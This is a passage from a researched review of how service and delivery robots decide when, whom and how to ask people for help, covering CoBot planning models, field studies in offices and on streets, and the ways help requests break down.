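A new robot doesn't know how available or accurate the people in a building are, so the paper includes a method for learning this while it works. The robot mixes random actions with its current best policy and updates its estimates for each person. Solving a POMDP takes a lot of computation, so the robot computes a new policy only when a statistical test shows that its experience no longer fits the old estimates.

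In simulation, the robot needed 30 to 40 new policies when it was learning both availability and accuracy. Earlier methods needed between a thousand and a million on problems of similar size. After 5,000 runs, the robot estimated the two availabilities at 67% and 41%, close to the true values of 70% and 40%.

While learning, though, the robot averaged 3.021 points, less than the 5 it would have averaged if it had never asked anyone anything. A robot that only explored averaged −0.215, and one that always followed its current policy averaged 4.742. Learning also took 1,000 to 2,000 runs with just two potential helpers. By comparison, the CoBots made 3,199 runs in three and a half years, in buildings with dozens of offices.

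A lost robot also has trouble knowing who failed to answer its request. The method divides each failure among everyone the robot might have been asking, in proportion to how likely it was to be at each person's location. A person who always answers can therefore get a worse score because a neighbour was absent, and Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the estimates may never settle on the true values.

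They also applied the model to part of their own building, using a map with 60 points, 37 of them offices, and availability figures from an earlier study of the occupants. Each request subtracted 1 point and reaching the laboratory added 100. Under the resulting policy, the robot would take a longer route past more people likely to be available, as in the three-route example. The route was only planned on a map, and the paper doesn't report how many deliveries it would have saved.

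### Waiting for someone or fetching someone

Anyone nearby can tell the robot where it is, but only someone at the lift can press the lift button for it. If nobody is there, the robot must either wait or fetch someone. In Rosenthal and Veloso's 2012 algorithm, the robot always drives to the lift first, since most people in their survey preferred that and anyone already waiting for the lift can help with little effort. If nobody helps within a set time, the robot chooses an office, drives there, asks the occupant to come to the lift, and returns with them. If the occupant is out or refuses, the robot rules out that office and chooses another.

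It chooses the office with the lowest expected cost. Slightly simplified, the cost is

*cost* = *travel* + *a* × [*asking* + *w* × *walk* + (1 − *w*) × *F*] + (1 − *a*) × *F*

In this model, availability (*a*) means only that the person is in the office. Willingness (*w*) is separate and depends on how busy the person is and how recently and how often the robot has asked them. The *walk* term covers the person's trip to the lift, plus an allowance for helpers who don't know how to do the job and for helpers who find someone else already at the lift and feel they came for nothing. *F* is the penalty for failing and having to try another office.

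As an invented example, suppose *F* is 300 seconds and two people are at their desks. The nearer one is 20 seconds away but has helped twice this week, so the robot estimates their willingness at 0.3. The other is 60 seconds away with a willingness of 0.8. If asking takes 10 seconds and the walk back takes as long as the drive there, the total for the nearer office is 20 + 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 300 = 246 seconds. The total for the farther one is 60 + 10 + 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 300 = 178 seconds, so the robot should make the longer trip.

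Strictly, *F* should be the expected cost of the best remaining office, which depends on the offices left after that one. Computing this for every possible order of visits takes far too long in a real building, so Rosenthal and Veloso set *F* to a constant larger than the cost of any successful request.

#### When to stop waiting

Deciding how long to wait at the lift is harder. Rosenthal and Veloso first modelled arrivals as a *Poisson process*, in which people turn up at random at a constant average rate, and found that with this model the robot never left.

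If people arrive as a Poisson process, one every *m* minutes on average, the probability that nobody comes in the next *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/*m*), however long the robot has already waited. On a floor where someone comes every five minutes on average, the robot can expect to wait five minutes when it reaches the lift. After ten minutes alone, it can still expect to wait five more. If waiting was the better choice at the start, it still is, so a robot using this model should either leave at once or stay until somebody comes.

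In practice, a robot can learn from a long wait, because it can't be sure how often people arrive. An empty lobby may mean that a lecture has started or that everyone has gone home. A robot that allowed for this would lower its estimate of the arrival rate as the minutes passed, and would eventually have a reason to leave. Similarly, a person blocking a corridor usually moves within seconds, while a cart may stay for hours, so an obstacle that has been there for ten minutes will probably remain for a while.

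Rosenthal and Veloso instead borrowed a rule from the *ski-rental problem*. A skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski can rent skis for $1 a day or buy a pair for $10. The rule is to rent until the rent paid equals the purchase price, and then buy. The skier never spends more than twice what they would have spent if they had known the number of days in advance.

For the robot, waiting corresponds to renting and fetching someone corresponds to buying. If fetching a helper takes three minutes, the robot waits at the lift for three minutes and then goes to the offices. If someone turns up while it waits, it gets help as soon as it could have. If nobody does, it gets help after six minutes, twice as long as if it had gone straight to the offices. Leaving earlier would make the worst case worse in relative terms. A robot that left after one minute might miss someone who arrived a second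 later, and would get help after four minutes instead of about one.

The rule requires a reliable figure for how long fetching takes, but no assumption about when people arrive. If the first two people the robot asks refuse, the total can exceed the limit.

Rosenthal and Veloso tested the full algorithm in a simulation of four corridors with 28 offices. They took the arrival rates at the lift from observations on two floors of the real building, where someone came every five minutes on one floor and every ten on the other. A robot that only waited took five or ten minutes on average to find help, depending on the floor. One that went straight to the offices almost always found help in under three minutes, but interrupted somebody every time. The full algorithm took longer than going straight to the offices, but it halved office visits on the busier floor and cut them by 20% on the quieter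 one.

These savings are close to what a simple calculation gives. If people arrive at random and the robot waits three minutes, somebody will come in time 45% of the time on the five-minute floor and 26% on the ten-minute floor. Getting help would take about 3.9 and 4.8 minutes on average, compared with three minutes if the robot went to the offices at once. The robot's users therefore wait an extra minute or two so that office workers get fewer interruptions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much an interruption disrupts an office worker, which the simulation couldn't measure because it gave each simulated person a random willingness to help. The team also tried the algorithm on a real CoBot, where waiting times depended on how much of a novelty the robot still was.

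For robots that get stuck unexpectedly, *Help, Anyone?* proposes a much simpler rule than the CoBot planner's. The robot should ask whoever gave it the last command, or otherwise whoever is closest. The rule needs no history of each person, so it suits a home with two residents better than an office with dozens of workers.

### Separating the person from the circumstances

Someone who ignores a robot on Monday morning may be unhelpful, or may be late for a meeting. The 2011 model treats both cases as low availability. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) argue that a robot should distinguish between them, because a person's character stays much the same while their circumstances change from hour to hour.

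In one study, 140 people played an online game set in an office with 31 rooms. Each player acted as an IT administrator who went from room to room maintaining computers, usually under time pressure. A mail robot sometimes stopped the player and asked to be led to a room. Of 1,260 requests, players helped correctly with 29.3%, clicked "can't help" for 21.3% and ignored 45.3%. In the remaining cases, they helped wrongly or by mistake.

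The researchers fitted a formula to these responses:

*probability of helping* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)), where *f* = *h* − 0.05 − 5.90 × *b* − 8.60 × *b* × *q*

The player's underlying helpfulness is *h*, which is 0 for an average person. Busyness, *b*, is the minimum time the player's own task would take divided by the time available, so it is 0 during a break. The third number, *q*, is the share of the last five meetings at which the robot asked that player for help. The robot can observe *b* and *q* but has to infer *h* from how the player has responded before.

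For a robot that asked at two of the last five meetings, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Player | On a break | Moderately busy | Very busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation less helpful than average | 8% | 2% | Under 1% |
| Average | 49% | 20% | 4% |
| One standard deviation more helpful than average | 92% | 74% | 32% |

Both factors have large effects. A very busy but helpful person is four times as likely to help as an unhelpful person on a break. The formula multiplies *q* by busyness, so frequent requests don't make people with time to spare any less likely to help. But a moderately busy average player's chance of helping falls from 20% to 11% if the robot asks every time they meet.

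Nanavati and her co-authors then built a planner around the formula. It is a POMDP in which the only hidden quantity is the person's helpfulness, which is assumed to be fixed. The robot earns 1 point for reaching the right room and loses 0.2 points for every request, whether or not the person helps. Without help, it picks one of the 31 rooms at random. If only the next delivery counts, the robot should ask when the chance of help is above about 21%, and a moderately busy average player is just below that threshold. The planner can also have the robot ask someone whose helpfulness is uncertain in order to learn how helpful they are.

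The researchers compared this planner with two simpler ones in the same virtual office. One ignored differences between people, and the other ignored busyness and past requests, much like the 2011 model. A hundred new participants each met the full planner and one of the simpler ones, and each robot had 20 chances to ask for help.

| Average per participant | Full planner | Ignores individual differences | Ignores circumstances |
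|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7.76 | 9.64 | 10.40 |
| Requests that led to help | 3.83 | 3.26 | 3.48 |
| Requests that did not | 3.93 | 6.38 | 6.92 |
| Correct rooms reached | 4.29 | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Reward | 2.74 | 1.87 | 1.80 |

The full planner earned about 50% more reward, but much of the gain came from avoiding requests that people would have turned down. If those requests had carried no penalty, like unanswered requests in the 2011 model, its lead would have shrunk from about 0.9 points to about 0.35. How much a robot gains from modeling its helpers therefore depends partly on whether its designers penalize requests that get no result.

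Nanavati and colleagues acknowledge that their robot's task was simplified in some ways. The robot received exact data from the game on how busy each player was, whereas a real robot would have to guess from signs such as walking speed or a calendar. Only one person was in the office at a time. They also raise a concern about fairness, because a robot that learns who is helpful will keep going back to the same people. If women are more likely to help, or others expect them to, women may end up doing more of the work. They suggest penalising the robot for asking the same person repeatedly.

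#### Estimates that change too quickly or too slowly

A robot that learns from refusals must also decide how much weight to give each one. Nanavati and colleagues slowed their robot's learning because the formula mispredicted 22% of responses in testing and a single refusal might mean very little.

In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot called MICoBot shares a task with one person and negotiates who will do each step. It estimates how likely the person is to help. The robot leaves too much of the work to the person if this estimate is too high, and attempts steps it is likely to fail if the estimate is too low. In one session, the person refused two requests in a row and the estimate fell to 5%. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. The two refusals were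 a poor guide to the person's willingness, since the person agreed once they knew why the robot was asking. The robot would not have learned this if it had stopped asking after the second refusal.

A supervisor's behaviour can also change in response to the robot's performance. *When To Seek Help* (2024) models the supervisor's trust in the robot as the hidden quantity in a POMDP. The robot observes how its last attempt went and how difficult the next one is, then chooses whether to ask for help or go ahead. In the model, which the researchers fitted to people's behaviour, trust shifts with each success, failure and request. A request can therefore be worth making or avoiding because of its effect on later tasks.

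*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) adds the possibility that help would do no good. Its robot explores partly unknown terrain and repeatedly chooses between carrying on and calling an operator. The factors hidden from the robot include the operator's expertise and whether human help is likely to improve progress. A neural network summarises the robot's recent history and a map of its immediate surroundings, so the robot can respond to trends, such as a period without progress or the start of a recovery. The robot doesn't calculate explicit probabilities for the hidden factors.

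The work a request creates for a person also depends on what the robot asks. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a robot is unsure which of several objects it can get past, and it can ask a person about any combination of them. The model assigns a cost to each interaction and to each object the person has to check, and the robot looks for the series of questions that will identify a safe path at the lowest expected cost. The robot therefore shouldn't ask about an object that wouldn't affect its choice of path, however uncertain it is about that object.

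### Looking where people are likely to be

The lift algorithm relied on known offices with an occupancy sensor in each. A robot in an open hall with a cafeteria and several entrances first has to find somebody. Stuede, Lerche and colleagues tested a method for this on the ground floor of a university building in Hannover (*Behavior-Tree-Based Person Search for Symbiotic Autonomous Mobile Robot Tasks*, 2021).

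Over two working days, their robot, Sobi, drove around and recorded where it saw people. The software divided the floor into squares one metre wide and estimated the rate at which people arrived in each, again using Poisson processes. When Sobi needs help, it picks up to six promising places, works out an efficient order for visiting them, and considers every combination of skipping a place, driving through it, or stopping there to wait. With six places there are 730 plans, including staying put.

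Each plan is a *behaviour tree*, a chart of actions that includes what the robot should try next when one fails. For each plan, the software calculates the probability that the robot will find a person and return within 200 seconds, then picks the plan with the highest probability. This took 4.8 seconds on average.

With a constant arrival rate, Stuede et al. would have faced the same problem as the lift algorithm, because the robot would have had no reason to stop waiting.

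Sobi gives up on a place after waiting long enough for a 90% chance that somebody would have appeared, which is 2.3 times the average gap between arrivals. On the CoBots' floor, where the average gap is five minutes, it would wait up to 11.5 minutes, whereas the ski-rental rule gives a limit of three. The ski-rental limit depends on how long the alternative takes, while Sobi's depends on how often people come by. Sobi's limit is therefore longer in quieter places, but it compares whole plans before it sets off, so it rarely has reason to choose a long wait there.

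The researchers compared plans in 588 runs over five working days. Sobi started either outside a storage room, where few people passed, or at an entrance to the cafeteria.

| Start | Strategy | Runs | Found someone | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage room | Behaviour tree | 86 | 98.8% | 120.5 s |
| Storage room | Search without waiting | 93 | 88.2% | 115.4 s |
| Storage room | Go to the busiest spot and wait | 86 | 62.8% | 101.1 s |
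| Storage room | Go to a busy spot nearby and wait | 90 | 65.6% | 89.1 s |
| Cafeteria | Behaviour tree | 112 | 91.1% | 35.5 s |
| Cafeteria | Search without waiting | 121 | 90.1% | 63.0 s |

At the storage room, the two strategies that went to a single spot have the shortest times, but those times exclude their many failures, each of which took more than 200 seconds. If every failure counts as 200 seconds, the nearby-spot strategy averages about 127 seconds and the behaviour tree about 121. The busiest spot on the map was a seating area, where people sat in slightly different places each time and the waiting robot often failed to detect them. At the cafeteria, the behaviour tree's advantage was speed, because it correctly kept Sobi where it was while the search-only strategy sent it driving around.

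A run counted as successful if a person was within two metres in front of Sobi for three seconds and the robot then returned to its starting point. Sobi never asked anyone for anything, so the 588 runs measure how well it found people. The success rate for getting help would be lower, since some of those people would have refused to walk back with it to a storage room. Stuede and colleagues left the approach and the request for help to later work.

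The STRANDS robots took helpers into account without modelling them, by choosing routes according to how likely each leg was to succeed at a given time of day. *Now or later?* (Pulido Fentanes, Lacerda and colleagues, 2015) described the chance of success on each leg as a combination of repeating cycles, such as daily and weekly ones. A leg past a door that people close every evening would be likely to succeed by day but not at night. On data from two real offices, this model predicted the outcomes of the robot's movements better than a fixed average for each leg.

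Hanheide reproduces an example in which the robot can complete its task at either of two places on opposite sides of its map, and the better choice changes with the time of day. The researchers attributed the higher success rates during office hours to the robot's requests for help, and did not count a rescue by a passer-by as a failure.

Their explanation is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the success rates alone. People also open their doors when they arrive and close them when they leave, which would produce the same daily pattern even if nobody ever helped the robot. The cause doesn't matter for choosing a route, but it would matter to someone deciding whether the robot could work night shifts, since propping the doors open would solve the problem of closed doors but not a lack of people to help.

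## When people agree to help

To plan where to look for help, a robot needs estimates of how often someone is there and how often that person agrees. The CoBot team measured both with a remotely operated robot in its three-day study of office workers, published in 2012.

### Office workers

The robot made 702 door checks over nine rounds of the offices. It found 130 doors open (19%) and got help at 78 of those (60%). A robot that tried every door in turn would therefore check about nine doors for each time it got help. Of the 624 checks that brought no help, 572 were at closed doors, so the robot went without help far more often because people were absent or wanted privacy than because they refused.

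An open door is only a rough sign that someone is available, because the room may be empty and a person behind a closed door might be glad to help. If some of the open rooms were empty, the people in the occupied ones agreed to help more than 60% of the time.

Nearly half the help also came from seven offices, which gave 36 of the 78 responses, or about five each in three days. Each office had one chance to respond in each of the nine rounds, so these seven responded 57% of the time. If every round covered the same doors, there were 78 doors, and the other 71 offices responded less than 7% of the time. The building's average of 11% therefore describes neither group well. A robot that learned which seven offices these were would get help much faster, but it would also concentrate the work on them, as Nanavati and colleagues warned.

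The robot asked for help with three tasks, one of which was moving chairs out of its way. People were not much more likely to refuse the longer requests than the short ones, although some who agreed then confirmed that they had done the task when they had not. *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans*, a later paper, summarises the result as people being willing to help regardless of the size of the request. That summary is too strong, because even the longer requests were small favours, and the result doesn't show how people would respond to a robot that needed ten minutes of their time.

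Gifts made no significant difference either. This fits what happened with the CoBots at the lift, where people helped even if they had never booked a task. But the study included only 130 open doors, so it could have missed a moderate effect. If the robot had offered a gift at half of them, a difference in success rate would have had to be about 17 percentage points to be statistically significant.

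Some people interrupted meetings to help the robot. A robot programmed never to disturb a meeting, as a designer might reasonably choose, would have received less help in this building. A count of responses leaves out the disruption to everyone else in the room, so it is harder to judge whether the help was worth having.

### Two weeks of deliveries

The office study measured how people responded to requests made for research. During CoBot-2's two-week deployment, people gave the robot real tasks, and Veloso and colleagues recorded how it spent the 9 hours and 13 minutes it worked on 140 of them.

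| What CoBot-2 was doing | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 6 h 17 min | 68% |
| Waiting for the people it served | 1 h 18 min | 14% |
| Waiting for help with the lift | 1 h 2 min | 11% |
| Waiting for someone to clear its path | 36 min | 7% |

The robot spent more time in total waiting for the people it served than for strangers at the lift, but it dealt with the people it served on every task and used the lift on only 66. It waited an average of 33 seconds per task for the people it served, and 56 seconds at the lift on the tasks that used it. Not all of the 33 seconds was delay. Someone might be looking for the object the robot had come to collect or arranging it in the basket, and a visitor might be finishing a conversation before following the robot.

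These waits are short, and Veloso and colleagues conclude that people were willing and able to help. But the waiting times don't include people who walked past, and the robot's rules for emailing the researchers and leaving unconfirmed deliveries limited the waits. Veloso and colleagues say the email was typically unnecessary.

People in the building were also well prepared. The team announced the robot by email and on notice boards, and more than a hundred occupants registered to use it. Even someone who had never used it could probably guess what help it needed at the lift.

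#### Curiosity at the lift

Curiosity probably shortened the waits. People normally came to the lifts every five or ten minutes, but Rosenthal and Veloso report that CoBot waited only one minute on average over 66 tasks between floors, because people were following the robot or were interested in its deployment. The number of tasks and the average wait match those of the two-week deployment, so these are almost certainly the same tasks, and the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence that people help quickly.

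Rosenthal and Veloso then tested the version of the robot that stops waiting for help at the lift and goes to find someone in an office. By then the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds at the lift before it left.

The one-minute figure is how long a robot waited when it stayed until help came, while the 190 seconds is how long a robot waited before giving up, so the difference doesn't show that people had become three times slower to help. After giving up, the robot still had to drive to an office, persuade someone to help and bring them back. The ski-rental rule based the waiting limit on the roughly three minutes needed to fetch a helper, so the average could have been close to 190 seconds whether help would have come just after the robot left or hours later.

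The second test still suggests that help had become slower. If helpers had kept arriving at random after one minute on average, the robot would have waited more than three minutes only about 5% of the time. Rosenthal and Veloso don't report how often it left the lift, so we can't work out the new average. They describe 190 seconds as much shorter than the five to ten minutes expected of a robot that never leaves. This comparison has the same flaw, because the robot still had no help after 190 seconds.

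#### What people predict about repeated requests

Of these CoBot studies, only Rosenthal and Veloso's survey of 50 people covers repeated requests, and it measured only whether participants expected to help. Being in a meeting, the time since the robot's last request and the number of requests that week all had a statistically significant effect on their answers.

People also disliked making unnecessary trips to help. In the survey, 69% of participants said they would help again within eight hours if they had left their office and found nobody else at the lift. Only 47% said they would if somebody else had turned up at the lift in the meantime. The effort is the same in both cases, so people seem to care whether the robot really needed them. Similarly, 80% said they would be more likely to leave their office if the robot had already looked for help at the lift. Even after an unnecessary trip,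 83% said they would help again at some point.

Distance mattered as well. Most participants would walk up to 15 metres, and 17% would come from anywhere in the building.

The researchers recruited survey participants through a university website that advertises studies, so some may never have worked in an office like the ones on the maps. Participants predicted that they would be less likely to help if they were in a meeting, but some workers in the office study left meetings to help. A robot would do better to try elsewhere first when people are in a meeting, but it need not rule out asking them.

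### Strangers indoors

Office workers who see a robot every day may feel some responsibility for it. Cero, an office robot that fetched and carried things for people with limited mobility, sometimes needed someone to load or unload an object. In 2006, the researchers behind it tested whether people would help if they had never encountered the robot and had no access to its services. They were somewhat willing, depending on the situation and how busy they were when it asked.

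The German project FRAME (2017 to 2020) built a robot to carry mail through closed doors and between floors with help from people nearby. In *Now I need help!*, Liebner, Scheidig and Gross describe how it chooses whom to ask. It detects people up to about 10 metres away and gives priority to those walking towards it, on the assumption that someone walking away is less likely to help. When a person comes within 3 metres, it asks "Could you help me to pass the door, please?" and blinks the lights on its head. The person accepts by touching its screen.

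In January 2019, the researchers sent 20 people to a secretary's office by a route that passed the robot, without telling them what to do when they met it. Ten met it at a closed door and ten at a lift. Helping took an average of 27 seconds at the door and 92 seconds at the lift, where the helper had to stay with the robot because it could not yet ride alone. Helpers stood about a metre from the robot, and none felt uncomfortable.

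These 20 uninstructed people had agreed to take part, and they were walking down the corridor because the researchers had sent them. The trial is good evidence that people can follow the robot's instructions without training, but weaker evidence that a stranger on the way to a meeting would stop. Liebner and colleagues left waiting time out of the results because the set-up made it meaningless.

In the researchers' later trials, at a technical university, potential helpers tried to test the robot's limits. The researchers suspected that people elsewhere might be more willing to simply follow its instructions. The CoBot results also come from a university, so they may not carry over to a hospital or a factory, and it isn't clear whether people there would help more or less.

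### Strangers on the street

A robot on the street can ask many more people for help, but each of them has less obligation to give it. The Autonomous City Explorer (ACE), a robot with no map or satellite positioning, had to find its way to the Marienplatz, Munich's central square, by asking pedestrians. *Robots asking for directions* (Weiss, Igelsböck and colleagues, 2010) describes how people showed it the way by pointing and by marking the goal on a picture on its touch screen. One aim of the field trial was to assess how willing passers-by were to help the robot.

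ACE reached the square. According to Zyga (2009), in *Robot Navigates City by Asking for Directions*, the journey of about 1.5 kilometres took some five hours and involved 38 people. That is an interaction roughly every 40 metres. The robot was making good progress until it came to a busy pedestrian area, where 21 curious onlookers stopped to look at it. Curiosity had brought CoBot quick help at the lift, but in Munich it held the robot up. (*Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* gives two hours for the trial by Weiss and colleagues, which may have been a different run.)

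A record of 38 people who interacted with ACE doesn't show how many ignored it. The best-known stories of people helping delivery robots have the same problem, because people are likely to film and share a rescue more often than a stuck robot that everyone walks past. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes how Dobrosovestnova and colleagues saw passers-by in Tallinn free robots from the snow soon after a delivery company had introduced them. The observers argued that the robots' cuteness encouraged people to help. Nobody had to ask the helpers, who could see that the wheels were stuck and that a push would fix it.

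Field studies that could supply the missing counts are still scarce, as *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) points out. Commercial robots increasingly work on pavements, where researchers can watch but not control them.

#### A robot stuck in Sydney

The most useful figures come from *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, a 2025 University of Sydney study that estimated how many people walked past. Two hidden operators drove the robot, a white box on wheels labelled "on delivery", up to a puddle with leaves in it and stopped it there as if it were unsure whether to continue. Its two lenses then flipped open. Anyone who bent down and looked in saw a picture of the puddle, an explanation of the problem and a request for help, and could reply aloud.

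In 15.5 hours, people helped the robot 29 times. The rates in this table follow from the researchers' counts:

| Place | Hours | People passing per minute | Times people helped | Times per hour | Passers-by for each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement at the edge of campus | 6.5 | 7.3 | 14 | 2.2 | About 200 |
| Main path to public transport | 5.5 | 28.2 | 10 | 1.8 | About 930 |
| Courtyard | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5 | 1.4 | About 210 |

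Overall, the robot got help about once for every 450 people who passed. The true rate was somewhat higher, because the robot wasn't stuck the whole time and 17 of the 29 cases involved groups. The researchers also estimated the foot traffic from only 15 minutes of video at each place. Even so, the rate was far lower than in the office study, although plenty of people passed the robot in Sydney. The main path had nearly four times as many passers-by as the pavement, but the robot got slightly less help per hour there.

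Most people never noticed the robot. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to attract attention because the campus had no other mobile robots. People evidently need time to be curious, and many of these were commuters.

The researchers interviewed 21 people who had looked at the robot and moved on. Nine hadn't realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it did but left it alone. Five of these thought of it as somebody else's property, including two who were afraid of breaking it, and three felt unqualified and assumed a professional should deal with it. Some passers-by looked around for whoever was in charge.

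Fewer than half of the people who noticed the robot and left knew it was in trouble and chose not to help, mostly for considerate reasons. A sign saying that anyone may help and that the robot is hard to break might persuade some of them, but it would not affect the larger number of people who never noticed the robot.

People who helped usually enjoyed it. In 23 of the 29 cases they told the robot to go ahead, while in others they cleared the leaves or pushed it. Some felt sorry for the robot, one worried that a customer's delivery would be late, and four believed they were helping to train its software. Those four were mistaken, because the robot was under remote control. A company that encouraged this belief would need to make sure it was true.

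#### Other people nearby

Psychologists have long found that people are less likely to help someone in trouble when others are present, which they call the *bystander effect*. Liu, Korbanka and colleagues found the same pattern with a social robot in two experiments with 401 and 616 participants (*The Bystander Effect in Human-Robot Interaction*). This could explain why there was so little help per person on the busiest path in Sydney, although commuters being in a hurry would explain it equally well.

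In Sydney, however, the presence of others sometimes encouraged people to get involved. One passer-by changed course to look into the robot after seeing a group do so. A hesitant group was about to leave when another group came over, and after the two groups talked, they all joined in. People probably take their cue from those around them. They see a stuck robot as somebody else's business when everyone walks past, but feel it is acceptable to help once one person has bent down to look. If so, a robot in a crowd should concentrate on getting a first helper, for instance by addressing one person directly.

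### How the robot asks

The Sydney researchers had avoided spoken requests because they didn't want bystanders to feel obliged to help. When few people responded, they made the robot more noticeable. They added a flagpole that could wave, turn as if searching, and nod towards an individual. On the pavement, people helped 2.3 times an hour without the flag and 2.0 times with it. The researchers then added a two-note beep. On the main path, the rate rose from 1.6 to 2.0 an hour, a difference of a couple of people. The beep made more passers-by glance up, including some who had been looking at their phones.

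Of the 12 helpers who said the flag or beep had made them stop, nine hadn't taken it as a request for help. Among the people who left, two thought the flag was a greeting and three thought the beep was a warning to keep clear. Two helpers said they had understood only because the robot used both signals together.

Similar signals had seemed more promising in a workshop. In *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration*, Yu, Hoggenmueller and Tomitsch (2024) asked 17 people from robotics, design and urban studies to take turns playing a stuck robot. The player sat in a cardboard box on wheels, with a stick for pointing, and had to get help from a "pedestrian" without using words. Players tried addressing the other person, showing where they wanted to go and displaying emotion. But a pedestrian in a workshop isn't on the way to somewhere else, and probably expects the robot to do something.

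Members of the same group compared spoken, emotional and playful requests in *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, using virtual reality. Each of 24 participants wore a headset and met a delivery robot that was blocked, unable to press a traffic-light button, or stuck and in need of a push. It asked in one of three ways:

- It spoke, for example saying "Please push me out of this spot" and "I am stuck".
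- It showed a sad face.
- It projected a game onto the ground. When it was stuck, for instance, the participant could push it towards ghosts as in *Pac-Man*.

Participants rated themselves more willing to help when the robot used the game than when it used speech. The difference was clearest when the robot needed a push, which took the most effort. Two participants said the game took their mind off the work. The sad face also did better than speech when the robot needed a push.

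Speech was the clearest of the three ways of asking, but also the least polite. Sixteen participants commented on rudeness, seven said they felt obliged to help, and one worried that the robot might hurt them if they disobeyed. Five participants still liked speech best because it was clear. With the sad face, people could tell that something was wrong but often not what to do about it, and one thought it meant a flat battery. Two thought the projected games were advertisements.

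These ratings are hard to relate to how often people helped, because almost everyone did. Participants refused only 7 of 216 requests: two with speech, two with the game and three with the sad face. Their reasons suggest a trade-off, since those who refused the spoken requests didn't want to push the robot, whereas those who refused the game or the sad face hadn't fully understood what the robot needed. On a street, where people give a robot a second or two, misunderstandings would probably prevent far more people from helping than they did in a headset.

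The experiment also compared only one way of speaking with one game. The robot's spoken requests began with "please" but were still instructions, and a question like the FRAME robot's might have annoyed fewer people. *Communicating Robotic Help Requests* (Westhoven and van der Grinten, 2020) describes an online experiment that varied the politeness of a robot's language, its eye expressions and its coloured lights. The 139 participants watched videos of a robot head and said whether they would help it. The effects of the wording and the lights each depended on the robot's eye expression. Participants' general attitudes to robots mattered too. Designers therefore can't expect the most polite wording to work with any face, and some of the people who refuse will already have made up their minds about robots.

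Only one of these comparisons, the one with the flag and the beep, took place on a real street, and changing the robot's manner had little measurable effect there. The robots that got help most reliably in real buildings simply said what they needed, as CoBot-2 did at the lift.

People may also tire of a request that works once. Four participants in the virtual-reality study said they might stop helping a talking robot if they met it often, and one said that being asked once or twice would be acceptable but not "every day on the road". Four others said they would help the playful robot again. They were all speaking after about an hour in a laboratory, though, and the appeal of a projected game may also fade with repetition. After repeated encounters, people on their way to work might prefer a robot that briefly tells them which button to press.

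## How help requests break down

A help request can still fail after the robot has found someone to ask. The person may not reply, or may give an unusable or wrong answer. People sometimes say they have done something when they haven't, or comply with a request they should have refused. Each problem needs a different remedy, partly because the robot detects some immediately and never detects others.

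### Nobody answers

CoBot-2 emailed the research group after waiting five minutes for help, but if nobody pressed "Done" at the end of a task, it recorded the task as complete and left.

The email suits a robot that can't move without help, because it redirects the request from bystanders to a supervisor. But it works only if someone reads the email and is free to come, and a supervisor of several robots may be busy with another one. CoBot-2 ran for two hours each weekday at times the team had announced, so someone was probably available.

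Recording an unconfirmed task as complete also has a practical purpose. The scheduler fits each booking into a window of time, so a robot that waited indefinitely outside an empty office would be late for everyone after that. Whether the default hides a failure depends on the task. Veloso and colleagues give the number of each type:

| Task | Number | What silence at the end could mean |
|---|---|---|
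| Go to a room | 52 | Probably nothing, because arriving was the task |
| Deliver a spoken message | 56 | Nobody heard the message |
| Carry an object | 29 | The object is still in the basket |
| Escort a visitor | 3 | The visitor went somewhere else |

So in 88 of the 140 tasks, the robot could arrive at the right place and still fail. Veloso and colleagues count all 140 as completed and don't report how many ended without anyone pressing the button. Many of the unconfirmed tasks may have gone well, since the log looks the same whether someone took the printout and forgot to press the button or the office was empty.

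The default could also mislead the person who sent the printout. The robot reported the task to the scheduler as finished, and the website showed senders their completed tasks. The sender would have had no reason to check, even though the robot might still be carrying the printout to its next job. A separate "unconfirmed" status, with an email to the sender, would have been a simple way to fix much of this, since the sender can usually ask the recipient whether the printout arrived.

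### The robot cannot use the answer

People who happen to be near a robot often don't know what it is doing or why it is confused, so they may misunderstand its question. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009), in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*, took up the problem of what a robot should tell people when it asks. The three researchers later tested four kinds of information that a robot can add to a question:

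- what is around it
- its best guess at the answer
- how uncertain it is about that guess
- what its sensors are picking up

Two Wizard of Oz experiments compared different combinations of information that a robot could give people when asking for help. In one, a toy robot asked people about the shapes of the blocks they were building with. In the other, a real mobile robot asked where it was. The same combination produced the most accurate answers in both experiments, even though the questions had little in common. It also did better than a combination that specialists in human-robot interaction had predicted would be best. Designers should therefore test their questions on ordinary people, because even experienced colleagues may misjudge what a passer-by needs to know.

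When a robot includes a guess in its request, as in "I think I'm outside the kitchen. Is that right?", people can answer more easily than if they had to find its position on a map. But someone in a hurry may say yes without looking. If the robot adds that it is unsure, the person has a reason to check.

A different approach is to have software choose the wording. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes an earlier method called *inverse semantics*, in which the robot picks the request most likely to make a person take the right action. The fuller version of the method models both what is in the room and how the listener will interpret the words. If two carts are blocking a corridor, for example, "Please move the cart" is ambiguous, so the robot would specify "the cart next to the printer." This works only if the listener knows where the printer is. A limitation,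 according to the paper, is that earlier work did not test how well people with different knowledge of the scene, or of the robot's interface, could act on the same request.

The stuck robot in Sydney gave people the information they needed if they bent down to look. In 27 of the 29 cases where people helped, they had read its explanation of the problem. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* reports that they commonly examined the puddle and the path ahead before replying. A robot needs helpers to do this because someone who says "go ahead" without looking gives it no new information.

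Tests without real people can't detect misunderstandings of this kind. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tests AI models on whether to ask a person about a failure, but the person is replaced by a script that gives the same replies however the model words its question. The test can show whether a model asks at a good moment, but it scores a confusing question as highly as a clear one.

#### Directions that depend on pointing

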